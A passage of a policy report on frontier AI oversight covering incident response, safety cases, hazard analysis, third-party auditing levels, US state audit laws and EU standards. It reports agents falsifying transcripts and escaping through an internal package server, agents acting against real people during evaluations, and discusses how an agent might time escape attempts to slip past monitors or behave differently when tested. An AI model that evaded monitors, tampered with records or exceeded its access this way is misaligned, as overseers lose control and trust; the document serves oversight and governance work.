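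MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's May workshop warned that agents may fail faster than people can react, which is a reason to make shutdown automatic. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* adds that isolating one computer may not stop an agent connected to many services. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce an incident, since a model can respond differently to similar conditions. Keeping the weights and the test environment would at least give them something to study.

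The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar points out that the agencies list the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network as layers to monitor, but not the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts on other systems. Records from those systems are useful because the agent doesn't write them. The falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face case support his point. He also objects that the document offers little to outside victims.

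### The UK's view of what is most urgent

Four days before the US agencies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its own account of the practices and controls that developers most urgently need. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI argues that progress has outpaced several ways of managing risk and overseeing models, especially because risks now appear during development. A company that tests a model only before release would look for them too late. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, likewise describes the guidance as addressing gaps in training and evaluation.

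AISI wants to develop best practice with companies and other governments' technical bodies, including CAISSI, rather than impose requirements. This work could later inform formal standards. Starting with best practice makes sense when few people have experience of containing such agents, but developers can ignore the advice in the meantime.

The institute has had to follow similar advice itself. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents in one of them took unauthorised actions against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how, before resuming most of its work, the institute tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reassessed the design of the evaluations and their environments.

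### Why a list of precautions isn't enough

Suppose two companies follow all ten US practices. One has a monitor that catches 99% of staged escape attempts and raises an alarm within a minute. The other's monitor catches 40%, and somebody reads the alerts the next morning. An auditor with a checklist could tick the same box for both companies, because both monitor their agents.

The agencies advise organisations to start or resume a run only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, but don't specify what should satisfy those leaders. A committee could add numerical thresholds, such as requiring every monitor to catch 99% of staged attempts, but the same threshold might be excessive for an agent that formats documents and far too lax for one that can change the company's training software.

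A standard for preventing loss of control could be prescriptive or goal-based. A prescriptive standard specifies the measures a company must carry out. A goal-based standard sets the goal, and the company has to show that its own measures achieve it. Prescriptive rules are easier to audit and work well when engineers have long experience with the same kind of product. Goal-based rules suit new or varied products better, but an assessor has to judge whether the company's reasoning is sound.

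The main tool of the goal-based approach is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to AI companies, arguing that they should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

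A company begins a safety case with a claim, such as "this agent is acceptably safe for writing code inside our company". It then divides the claim into premises that would together make it true, and supports each premise with evidence such as test results. A good case also lists the doubts that could defeat a premise, often called defeaters, and explains how the company has dealt with them. The case can still include the agencies' precautions, but the company has to explain how much each one reduces the risk.

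### A safety case for a coding agent

Suppose an AI company gives a coding agent 20,000 tasks a month on its own software. The company claims that the agent won't cause serious harm by exceeding its limits. (All the figures in this example are invented, and a real case would be much longer.)

| Premise | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely tries to exceed its limits | It made no attempt in 3,000 test tasks | It may have recognised the tests |
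| The monitor catches nearly every attempt | It caught 190 of the 200 attempts that testers staged | The agent's own attempts may be harder to spot |
| A missed attempt can't do serious damage | A review found that the agent can change only code that the company has backed up | Somebody may have widened its access since the review |

By the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 clean tests put the upper bound at about one attempt per 1,000 tasks, or 20 a month. The monitor missed 5% of the staged attempts, so at that rate about one real attempt a month would go unnoticed. If staff can undo whatever the agent does, the company might reasonably accept that.

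The premise that the agent rarely tries is the weakest. The calculation assumes that the agent behaves in tests as it does at work, and if it doesn't, another 30,000 tests of the same kind wouldn't help. The company could look at real use instead, but six months and 120,000 tasks without an alarm wouldn't show that the agent rarely tries, because an agent whose attempts all escaped the monitor would leave the same record. The first two premises can therefore fail together.

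The company can do more to strengthen the monitor, by having people who know how it works try to get past it and fixing each gap they find. The limits on damage are easier still to ensure, because conventional software can enforce them and an auditor can check them.

If the weakest premise were false, an agent that made constant attempts would soon get caught. An agent that made one attempt when the monitor was likely to miss it would be more dangerous. The 5% is only an average over the testers' attempts, so the chance of missing a well-timed attempt could be higher. The whole case then depends on how much damage one unnoticed attempt could do. Backups may be enough protection if the agent can alter only ordinary code, but not if it can alter the monitor or the training of its successor.

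OpenAI has arranged for outsiders to examine similar premises. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will assess claims that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, and that models haven't attempted it during internal use. Apollo will also assess whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. If they would, finding no attempts during internal use is much stronger evidence that none occurred.

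### What safety engineers find missing

Feakins and colleagues examined existing proposals for AI safety cases by the standards of conventional safety engineering. Their main criticism is that most proposals concentrate on the decision to deploy a finished model. The developer argues that the model is safe because testing found nothing alarming. No one would accept that argument for an aircraft engine. Engineers consider an engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and tests of the finished engine are only part of the evidence.

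Feakins and colleagues want the case to run from the start of development until the developer retires the system. For AI, it would cover choices such as whether to change training to limit a model's knowledge of weapons, or whether to adopt a new design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read. The design choice matters especially for loss of control, because adopting the new design may remove the evidence the developer's monitors rely on.

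They also find weaknesses in the arguments. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. The equivalent in the coding example would be citing the 3,000 clean tests without stating the premise that the agent behaves the same way at work, which would leave readers with no assumption to challenge.

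Feakins and colleagues suggest that arguments about a company's organisation and training culture become more relevant as systems become more capable and opaque, because safety may then depend more on the people running them. Another proposal implied that such arguments are relevant only to less capable systems. The Hugging Face case supports Feakins and colleagues, since staff saw an alert and let the run continue.

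The comparison with engines is limited because an engineer can calculate how a stronger alloy will affect a blade, but an AI developer can't calculate how removing some documents from the training data will affect the finished model. A record of careful decisions is therefore weaker evidence for a model than for an engine. It is still better than no record, and it could help investigators trace a problem to its cause.

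Feakins and colleagues also object to a suggestion that regilators could turn successful safety cases into fixed rules. They argue that a safety case is meant to fit one system in one setting and must change as the system does. A technical standard could therefore specify what every case must contain and how assessors should review it, but it couldn't supply an argument for every developer to copy.

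### Hazards in the whole organisation

Before writing an argument, engineers look for the hazards it must address. Many conventional methods trace an accident to a failed part. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) also finds accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact badly.

The analyst lists the losses the organisation wants to avoid and the states that could lead to them. Next, the analyst maps who or what controls each part of the system. A controller can be a person, a team or a program, and each one takes actions and gets feedback on the results. The analyst then asks how each action could become unsafe, for example if the controller doesn't take it when it is needed, takes it too late or stops it too soon. Finally, the analyst works out what could cause each of these cases.

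Pausing a coding agent is one such action. Suppose an engineer can pause the agent but gets the monitor's alert 30 minutes after the agent does something suspicious. If the agent takes one action every two seconds, it will have taken another 900 by then. The pause comes too late, even though the monitor detected the problem and the pause button works. Testing only the model, or only the monitor's accuracy, would not reveal this delay.

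Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to a hypothetical AI company that uses a coding agent internally. They based the company on published safety frameworks, laws and other public documents. One hazard they identified was that safeguards no longer match what the current model can do. They also questioned whether the 30-minute monitoring delay in the documents was short enough.

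One part of the study looked for gaps in the published rules and produced about 50 findings. The documents describe access controls, sandboxes and monitoring in some detail, but they often don't identify who makes the decisions. They don't assign anyone to pause or restrict a model, write the access policy, or report incidents. They name someone who can expand a model's use in some circumstances, but no one who can reduce it.

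These gaps could undermine the safety case for the coding agent. Suppose an engineer requests access to one more folder for the agent, and a reviewer approves it because it seems harmless. After 50 such approvals, the agent may be able to change code that has no backup, because each reviewer checked one change and nobody was responsible for checking their combined effect. Reviewers may also become less careful after approving hundreds of harmless changes. Another of the study's methods is meant to detect this sort of gradual decline.

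The study doesn't show that any real company has these problems. Companies may have assigned the missing jobs without announcing it, and Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts could reasonably draw the system differently and find other hazards. STPA also doesn't estimate how likely each hazard is. A standard could still require developers to do such an analysis with their internal information and address every hazard in the safety case. An assessor could check that they had done both without knowing the probabilities.

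### OpenAI's proposal for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the results.) OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

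The guidelines answer part of the complaint by Feakins and colleagues because they apply before a model is finished, but they don't cover its later use inside or outside the company. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers would check training tasks for ways to earn rewards by cheating, strengthen and test the sandboxes, and store transcripts so that nobody can alter them. Developers would also measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set levels at which a training run can't go ahead.

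Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, according to the guidelines. If a grader rewarded innocent-looking reasoning, the model could learn to produce it without changing its behavior, and the monitor would lose one of its best sources of evidence.

Several senior people would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist among them. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert within a set time. That rule might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, since staff responded to the June alert.

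In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring because it is less certain of the model's alignment. As the model gains wider access, the company relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. The safety case then depends more on the premise that the model won't try to exceed its limits, and a failure could do more damage, so the case needs better evidence for that premise.

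Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that fully implementing OpenAI's September guidelines would put the industry "miles ahead" of where it is now, though he doubted whether it would be enough. The guidelines are more concrete than most safety frameworks, but OpenAI wrote them for itself and can change them.

### Can a developer argue for any conclusion?

A company that has spent heavily on training a model wants to conclude that the model is safe, and a good writer can make a plausible case for almost any conclusion. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a document that approves a decision somebody has already made. According to Feakins and colleagues, one critic of AI safety cases fears that writing them would make companies reason worse, and would prefer that developers focus on collecting evidence.

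A safety case can fail even in a mature industry. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. An AI company could make the same mistake by assuming that an agent is safe because it hasn't caused a disaster yet.

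One proposed remedy was to replace the safety case with a "risk case", which concentrates on what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues report that authorities including the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected this. They criticise AI researchers for recommending that reviewers read a risk case alongside the safety case, since its originators meant it to replace the safety case. They are right about the history, but that doesn't make the combination a bad idea. Critics who have to write the strongest case against a model, as Bloomfield and Rushby propose, may raise a doubt that its developer would rather leave out.

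Other industries also limit the writer's freedom in advance. An aircraft software developer who follows DO-178C gives the regulator a plan for the evidence it will produce, so it can't choose whichever results look best at the end. An AI developer could similarly commit to a minimum score for its monitor before testing it. UL 4600, the standard for driverless cars, lists many points that the writer of a safety case has to consider. It also calls for measurements during use that would reveal a false claim. In the coding example, the company could keep staging attempts and reopen the safety case if the monitor missed more than 5% of them.

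None of this works unless someone can reject a bad case. A British nuclear operator needs its regulator's permission for important steps, whereas everyone with a veto in OpenAI's proposal appears to work for OpenAI. They know the systems well, but they share the company's interest in finishing the model. Outside reviewers would help, provided they can see the evidence and refuse permission.

People inside the company still have to report bad news honestly. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with its major launches, resigned in protest and argued that the industry has to look beyond specific rules and laws to its culture. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* agrees and adds that people determined to game rules will always manage it. A standard can't create a good culture, but it can make some kinds of gaming harder. For example,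 a fixed requirement that an agent must have no access to its own monitor is difficult to argue around because an auditor can test for that access.

A standard could therefore prescribe the precautions that nearly every agent needs and require a safety case for the rest. It would also have to define which evidence counts and what "acceptably safe" means. OpenAI hopes that international standards will provide shared definitions of good evidence and minimum levels of rigour for safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, puts defining harms and acceptable risks first in its list of ten gaps. Without a definition of "acceptably safe", the company with the coding agent can decide for itself that one unnoticed attempt a month is acceptable.

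## Who checks that a standard is met?

A standard gives outsiders little confidence if only the developer checks compliance. Outside organisations already test many models, but these tests can check only some of a developer's claims. Suppose a developer claims that it won't release a model that scores too high on a virology test, and that its filter blocks 99% of dangerous biology questions. An evaluator with a customer's account can send the model such questions and count how many get through. But the evaluator can't tell whether staff ran the virology test on the version that customers now use, whether researchers inside the company use a version without the filter, or whether a manager overruled the safety team to meet a launch date.

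An auditor can look into all of this by reading test logs, training records and minutes, examining the security systems and interviewing staff, and then judge the findings against stated criteria. Very little of this happens in AI so far. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had only the access that any user has. Most assessments were one-off, and companies often updated their systems without letting evaluators examine them again.

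### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

Brundage and his co-authors define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, together with evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep, secure access to non-public information. The proposal covers developers that keep their weights private and whose models are no more than a year behind the best. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and so stand to benefit from demand for this work.

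They set out eight principles:

1. *Scope of risks.* Audits cover misuse, unintended behaviour (including loss of control), information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.
2. *The whole company.* Auditors examine the models and the systems around them, the computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions.
3. *Levels of assurance.* Each report states how much confidence readers can have in its conclusions.
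4. *Access.* Auditors see what they need, under arrangements that protect trade secrets.
5. *Continuous monitoring.* Auditors review slow-moving matters such as safety culture once or twice a year, respond to releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor fast-changing settings automatically. A finding lapses when the assumptions behind it no longer hold.
6. *Independent experts.* Auditors have no financial stake in the result and know the field well.
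7. *Rigour.* Auditors follow a standard process but choose their own measures, and record enough for another auditor to repeat the work.
8. *Clarity.* The board gets the full report, and the public gets a summary that the auditor confirms is fair.

Auditing the whole company is meant to avoid what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about the overall risk. The auditor may examine the flagship product while a riskier version runs internally, or someone may loosen a filter after the audit. Two components may each be safe alone but dangerous together. The public service may be well protected while the training infrastructure is not. The Hugging Face break-in illustrates this, because the agents that carried it out were not a product and escaped through an internal package server.

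### What each level lets an outsider conclude

The proposal's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ in how much the auditor can see and how far the auditor has to trust the company:

| Level | Time and access | What an outsider can conclude | What the auditor could still miss | Feasible (estimate from January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; test access to several versions of a system, some internal documents | Standard tests found no glaring problems in this system | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice | Already |
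| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper access to key systems, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across the company | The company ran its tests as described and followed its rules where the auditor looked | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and records, continuous monitoring | The company isn't hiding major training runs or serious safety gaps | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
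| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, unannounced inspections, checks on the hardware | The company's claims hold even if it has tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels depend on significant investment beginning soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, and want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. They think AAL-4 may eventually be necessary to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

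An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Readers would learn little about the company from this, because the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. An AAL-2 auditor could confirm that the company followed its release rule for a particular model. At OpenAI, an AAL-2 auditor who reviewed incident records and interviewed staff might have learned in June that agents had taken over the package server, but only if the auditor had chosen to look at the research environment.

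Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the higher levels several million dollars a year. A $1 million audit would be 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle at the lower levels.

Much like the evaluation assurance levels in the Common Criteria, these levels describe the depth of the audit, not the safety of the company. An AAL-3 auditor could conclude with high confidence that a developer's safeguards are poor, so a company that advertised "AAL-3" without the auditor's conclusion would mislead its customers.

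### How this compares with financial and security audits

A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against detailed accounting rules, and an ISO/IEC 27001 auditor has a standard list of controls. Brundage and colleagues find no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. Accountants also have thresholds for when an error is large enough to matter, but AI auditors have not agreed on how large a change in a model should invalidate an earlier finding. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published a first standard, AEF-1. It covers matters such as evaluators' independence and access, which help readers judge an evaluation but don't define what makes a model safe.

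In finance, the company under audit normally pays the auditor, and auditors paid this way have missed or tolerated enormous frauds, including those at Enron and Wirecard. Banning fees that depend on the result is not enough, because an auditor may still hope for next year's contract. Some financial rules also treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. A firm that did one $1 million AI audit would need about $7 million to $10 million in total annual fees to stay below those limits. Small evaluation groups may not have that much, and there are few frontier developers to spread the work across. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that AI may need a higher limit, but they want progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models in which auditors don't depend on the companies they audit. At AAL-3, they would require someone other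 than the audited company to pay.

Many AI experts own shares in AI companies. The proposal would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other experts take part if they disclose their shares.

*Access to confidential material.* Financial auditors routinely see private accounts, and security testers get permission to attack private networks. AI companies have more to lose from a leak, since anyone who copies the weights has the product. Auditors could work on the company's premises or through software that runs tests without revealing the weights. OpenMined has tested its software for this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do.

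An AI auditor may have far less money than either the developer or the people a model could harm. If a lawsuit could bankrupt the auditor, it may turn down the riskiest models, which most need an audit. Brundage and colleagues favour limited protection from liability for auditors who work in good faith and follow best practice, as long as victims can still hold someone responsible. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States set up after the Enron scandal. It would inspect audits and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. AI has no such body yet, so much of the pressure on auditors to do careful work has to come from concern for their reputation.

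### What the new state laws ask auditors to attest

Illinois has made audits compulsory before most of this is in place. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first US law to require third-party audits of large AI developers. California followed in September with two laws about the auditors themselves:

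| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | Large frontier developers, every year | Nobody | Nobody |
| What the law asks of auditors | A signed report on the developer's compliance and internal controls | Proof of expertise, if they want the state's designation | Registration, and a signed statement that they followed the law's rules |
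| What they measure against | The act's section on safety frameworks, including the developer's own framework | Measures and methods that the auditor proposes and the state considers | The law's rules for conducting audits |
| Date | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Criteria for designation by 1 January 2028 | Registry by 1 January 2029 |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit rule to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. These developers must publish and comply with a framework that describes how they approach ten matters, including capability thresholds, protection of unreleased weights, risks from internal use, and incorporation of national and international standards. The act doesn't specify what the capability thresholds should be.

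The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with this section of the act, describe material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the act doesn't define "internal controls". The act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but these govern how an auditor gathers and reports evidence, not how safe a model must be. The act doesn't require the auditor to test a model.

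The section also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about their compliance with their framework, which could give an auditor more to examine. If a developer publicly claimed that its model couldn't help anyone build a biological weapon, an auditor could ask what evidence supported the claim. The developer would not have broken this rule if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time.

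Illinois SB 315 limits the audit to compliance with the act's section on frameworks, although Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) summarises it as covering the whole act. Developers' duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours is in another section. An auditor would check whether the developer had followed its framework's procedures for handling incidents, but the act doesn't require the auditor to check every report to the state.

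The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. Those restrictions protect secrets, but with few notes to work from, another auditor may find it hard to repeat the audit. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

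California's SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria, by 2028, for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must submit the benchmarks and methods they intend to use. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards.

*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presents the law as a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments. But the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), explicitly doesn't require any developer to undergo one. The incentive to do so is mainly legal. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could use a good audit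 in its defence, but couldn't rely on it to end the lawsuit.

California's AB 1405 regulates auditors' conduct. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors can't negotiate for a job with a company they are auditing, or audit a company if a financial or other relationship would impair their independence. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Illinois has no such registry, and its first audits are due a year before California's registry opens.

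Both Illinois and SB 813 let the developer pay its auditor, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. Brundage and colleagues consider this arrangement inadequate in the long run. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum regards the California laws as groundwork for later audit requirements and expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit" (MLex, 2026).

### Evaluators inside the companies

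Some developers have offered outsiders more access than the law requires. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities and proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies to verify the slowdown. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove findings just because they were unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. OpenAI has since arranged for Apollo Research to examine some of its safety claims.

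Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that the plan was naive. He thinks auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But he also fears that evaluators with a desk and a badge will befriend the staff and find it hard to criticise them. Access therefore conflicts with independence, though rotating evaluators between companies might help keep them independent. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, expects decisions about what to remove from reports to be political and commercial, not technical.

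In the Hugging Face investigation, the investigators said redactions caused few problems, but they wanted other companies to stay willing to invite outsiders, and this affected some of their editorial judgements. An evaluator who stays for a year rather than six days, and hopes to be invited back, may feel more of this pressure.

Models may also behave differently for an evaluator inside the company. Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who they seemed to be working for. The average effects were small, but the models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. An embedded evaluator who used a staff account could therefore judge the models slightly safer than they are. Chiodo suggests sampling how models behave in situations that don't look like tests. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples don't reveal new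 problems before they occur.

### Testing by CAISSI

Government testers don't depend on developers for their income. In August 2024, the body that is now CAISI announced its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The agreements are voluntary. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release testing by CAISI and its British counterpart found safety problems that developers then fixed. They also report that a few collaborations with government institutes have included access to models' written reasoning or internal documents.

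This is closer to model evaluation than to an audit, because the testers mainly measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. They don't certify that the company has followed a standard, and a developer that dislikes the terms can decline to take part. But government testers have an advantage in fields such as nuclear weapons, where the relevant knowledge is secret. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire enough specialists to audit every developer, so they propose that private auditors do most of the work while governments set minimum requirements and punish negligent audits.

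### Can auditors work without settled criteria?

Under the Illinois act, a developer could raise a capability threshold in March, publish a justification within 30 days, release a model that the old threshold would have stopped, and pass its audit in December. The auditor would have confirmed only that the company followed its own policy. That check is useful because companies do break their policies, but customers could easily mistake it for a finding that the model is safe. They could misread ISO/IEC 42001 certificates in the same way.

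The usual reply is that auditing helps to produce the missing criteria. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, point out that Illinois requires an audit by a profession that doesn't yet exist. The big accounting firms know how to check a company against a list of controls but need expertise in frontier models, while evaluation labs have the expertise but don't usually attest compliance. (They add that many labs have research ties to developers, which they believe the act forbids. The text bars only a financial interest in the other party.)

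The Malackowskis compare the situation to electricity in 1894, when an insurance investigator opened Underwriters Laboratories in Chicago to test products that were burning down buildings. The laboratory's successors now write standards too, including UL 4600 for driverless cars. The Malackowskis also cite the Chicago Board of Trade, which defined grades of grain so that buyers no longer had to inspect every wagon. They co-founded an AI assurance company and would benefit from a new profession.

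The history they recount only partly supports the reply. In it, someone first finds a way to measure a technology, and a profession then forms around the measurement. An inspector can see whether a wire overheats or grain is mouldy. Illinois has ordered the audits before anyone has an equivalent measure for loss of control, and auditors might settle for checking whatever is easy.

Auditors could still develop criteria for some of a developer's practices. Suppose they find that one company responds to serious alerts within five minutes, another within an hour and a third the next morning. After a few incidents, they could see which response times were fast enough to stop an agent, and a standards committee could turn that into a requirement. This depends on comparing companies, and the confidentiality terms that Illinois allows may prevent auditors from sharing what they learned. A state could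 solve this by requiring auditors to report certain figures in a common format, with the companies' names removed. Response times are also easier to set criteria for than the level of pandemic risk the public should accept, which no number of audits can establish.

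## Who writes the standards, and what gives them force?

If auditors can't set the acceptable level of risk, somebody else has to decide it, write it down and give developers a reason to comply. Governments and companies are trying several ways of doing this:

| Route | Who writes the detailed rules | What binds a developer | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU harmonised standards | European standards bodies, at the European Commission's request | The AI Act, though the standards are voluntary | Loss of the presumption that the company meets the law |
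| EU Code of Practice | Independent experts | The AI Act, though signing the code is voluntary | For breaking the Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Each developer | State law | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Each developer | State law, from January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
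| White House accord | Each company, for its own controls | A voluntary promise | No penalty in the accord |
| Australian AI Standards | Government and parliament | A planned law | "Significant penalties", not yet set |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | A planned body backed by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Not yet clear | Not yet clear |

### Presumption of conformity in the EU

Since 1985, EU lawmakers have shared product regulation with standards bodies. The law sets broad requirements, and harmonised standards supply the technical detail. The European Commission described the process to the European Ombudsman in February 2026. The Commission asks a recognised standards body for a standard, experts draft it, and outsiders can comment. The Commission then checks the finished text against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then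 on, a company that follows the standard benefits from a "presumption of conformity", meaning the authorities presume it has met the legal duty that the standard covers.

The AI Act treats software that ranks job applicants as high-risk and requires a company that sells it to have a quality management system. If the company follows the harmonised standard, an inspector who finds its system inadequate has to show where it departed from the standard or where the standard falls short of the law. If the company uses its own method, it has to explain how that method meets each requirement. The standard is optional, but following it takes less work and gives the company more certainty.

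Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission has published a reference to that standard, EN 18286 on quality management, as the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the duties it supports will apply to the hiring software only from December 2027, because the EU postponed them until the standards could become available.

The Commission also ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the same purpose, partly because of "foundational differences" in how the two documents define risk. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which may be the organisation's own. The AI Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. The European adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't change this, because only a reference in the Official Journal creates the presumption of conformity. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore doesn't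 establish that a developer meets the Act's quality management duty.

None of this deals specifically with frontier models. The Commission issued its request for standards in 2023 and revised it in 2025. The revised version covers high-risk systems, not the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, and the Commission doesn't appear to have requested a standard for those duties.

If it did, the Commission would expect the drafters to write requirements that leave no room for arbitrary choices, and reproducible tests that demonstrate compliance objectively. A rule based on a simulated network attack could meet those criteria if it fixed the number of attempts and the budget, but a rule that loss of control must be "acceptably unlikely" could not.

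### The code that stands in for a standard

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any such model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses this risk. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act doesn't explain in detail how to do these things. Developers can rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists.

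Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice over about a year, with comments from around 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups. The Commission published it in July 2025.

This code comes closer to a standard for the gravest frontier risks than ISO/IEC 42001 does. Its safety and security chapter requires every signatory to examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. But the developer still defines its own levels of risk and decides which are acceptable. The companies' voluntary frameworks have the same gap, but a regulator can now ask a signatory to justify its choice.

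A developer that doesn't sign the code has to show the Commission that it meets the Act by other adequate means. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Signing doesn't bring a full presumption of conformity, which the Act reserves for harmonised standards. It mainly makes the regulator more predictable, because the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code.

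Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of annual turnover, which would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. It can also restrict a model or have it taken off the EU market. These penalties are for breaking the Act, so a company can't incur one just by departing from the code. But if a signatory ignored its commitments, the Commission would have an obvious place to start an investigation.

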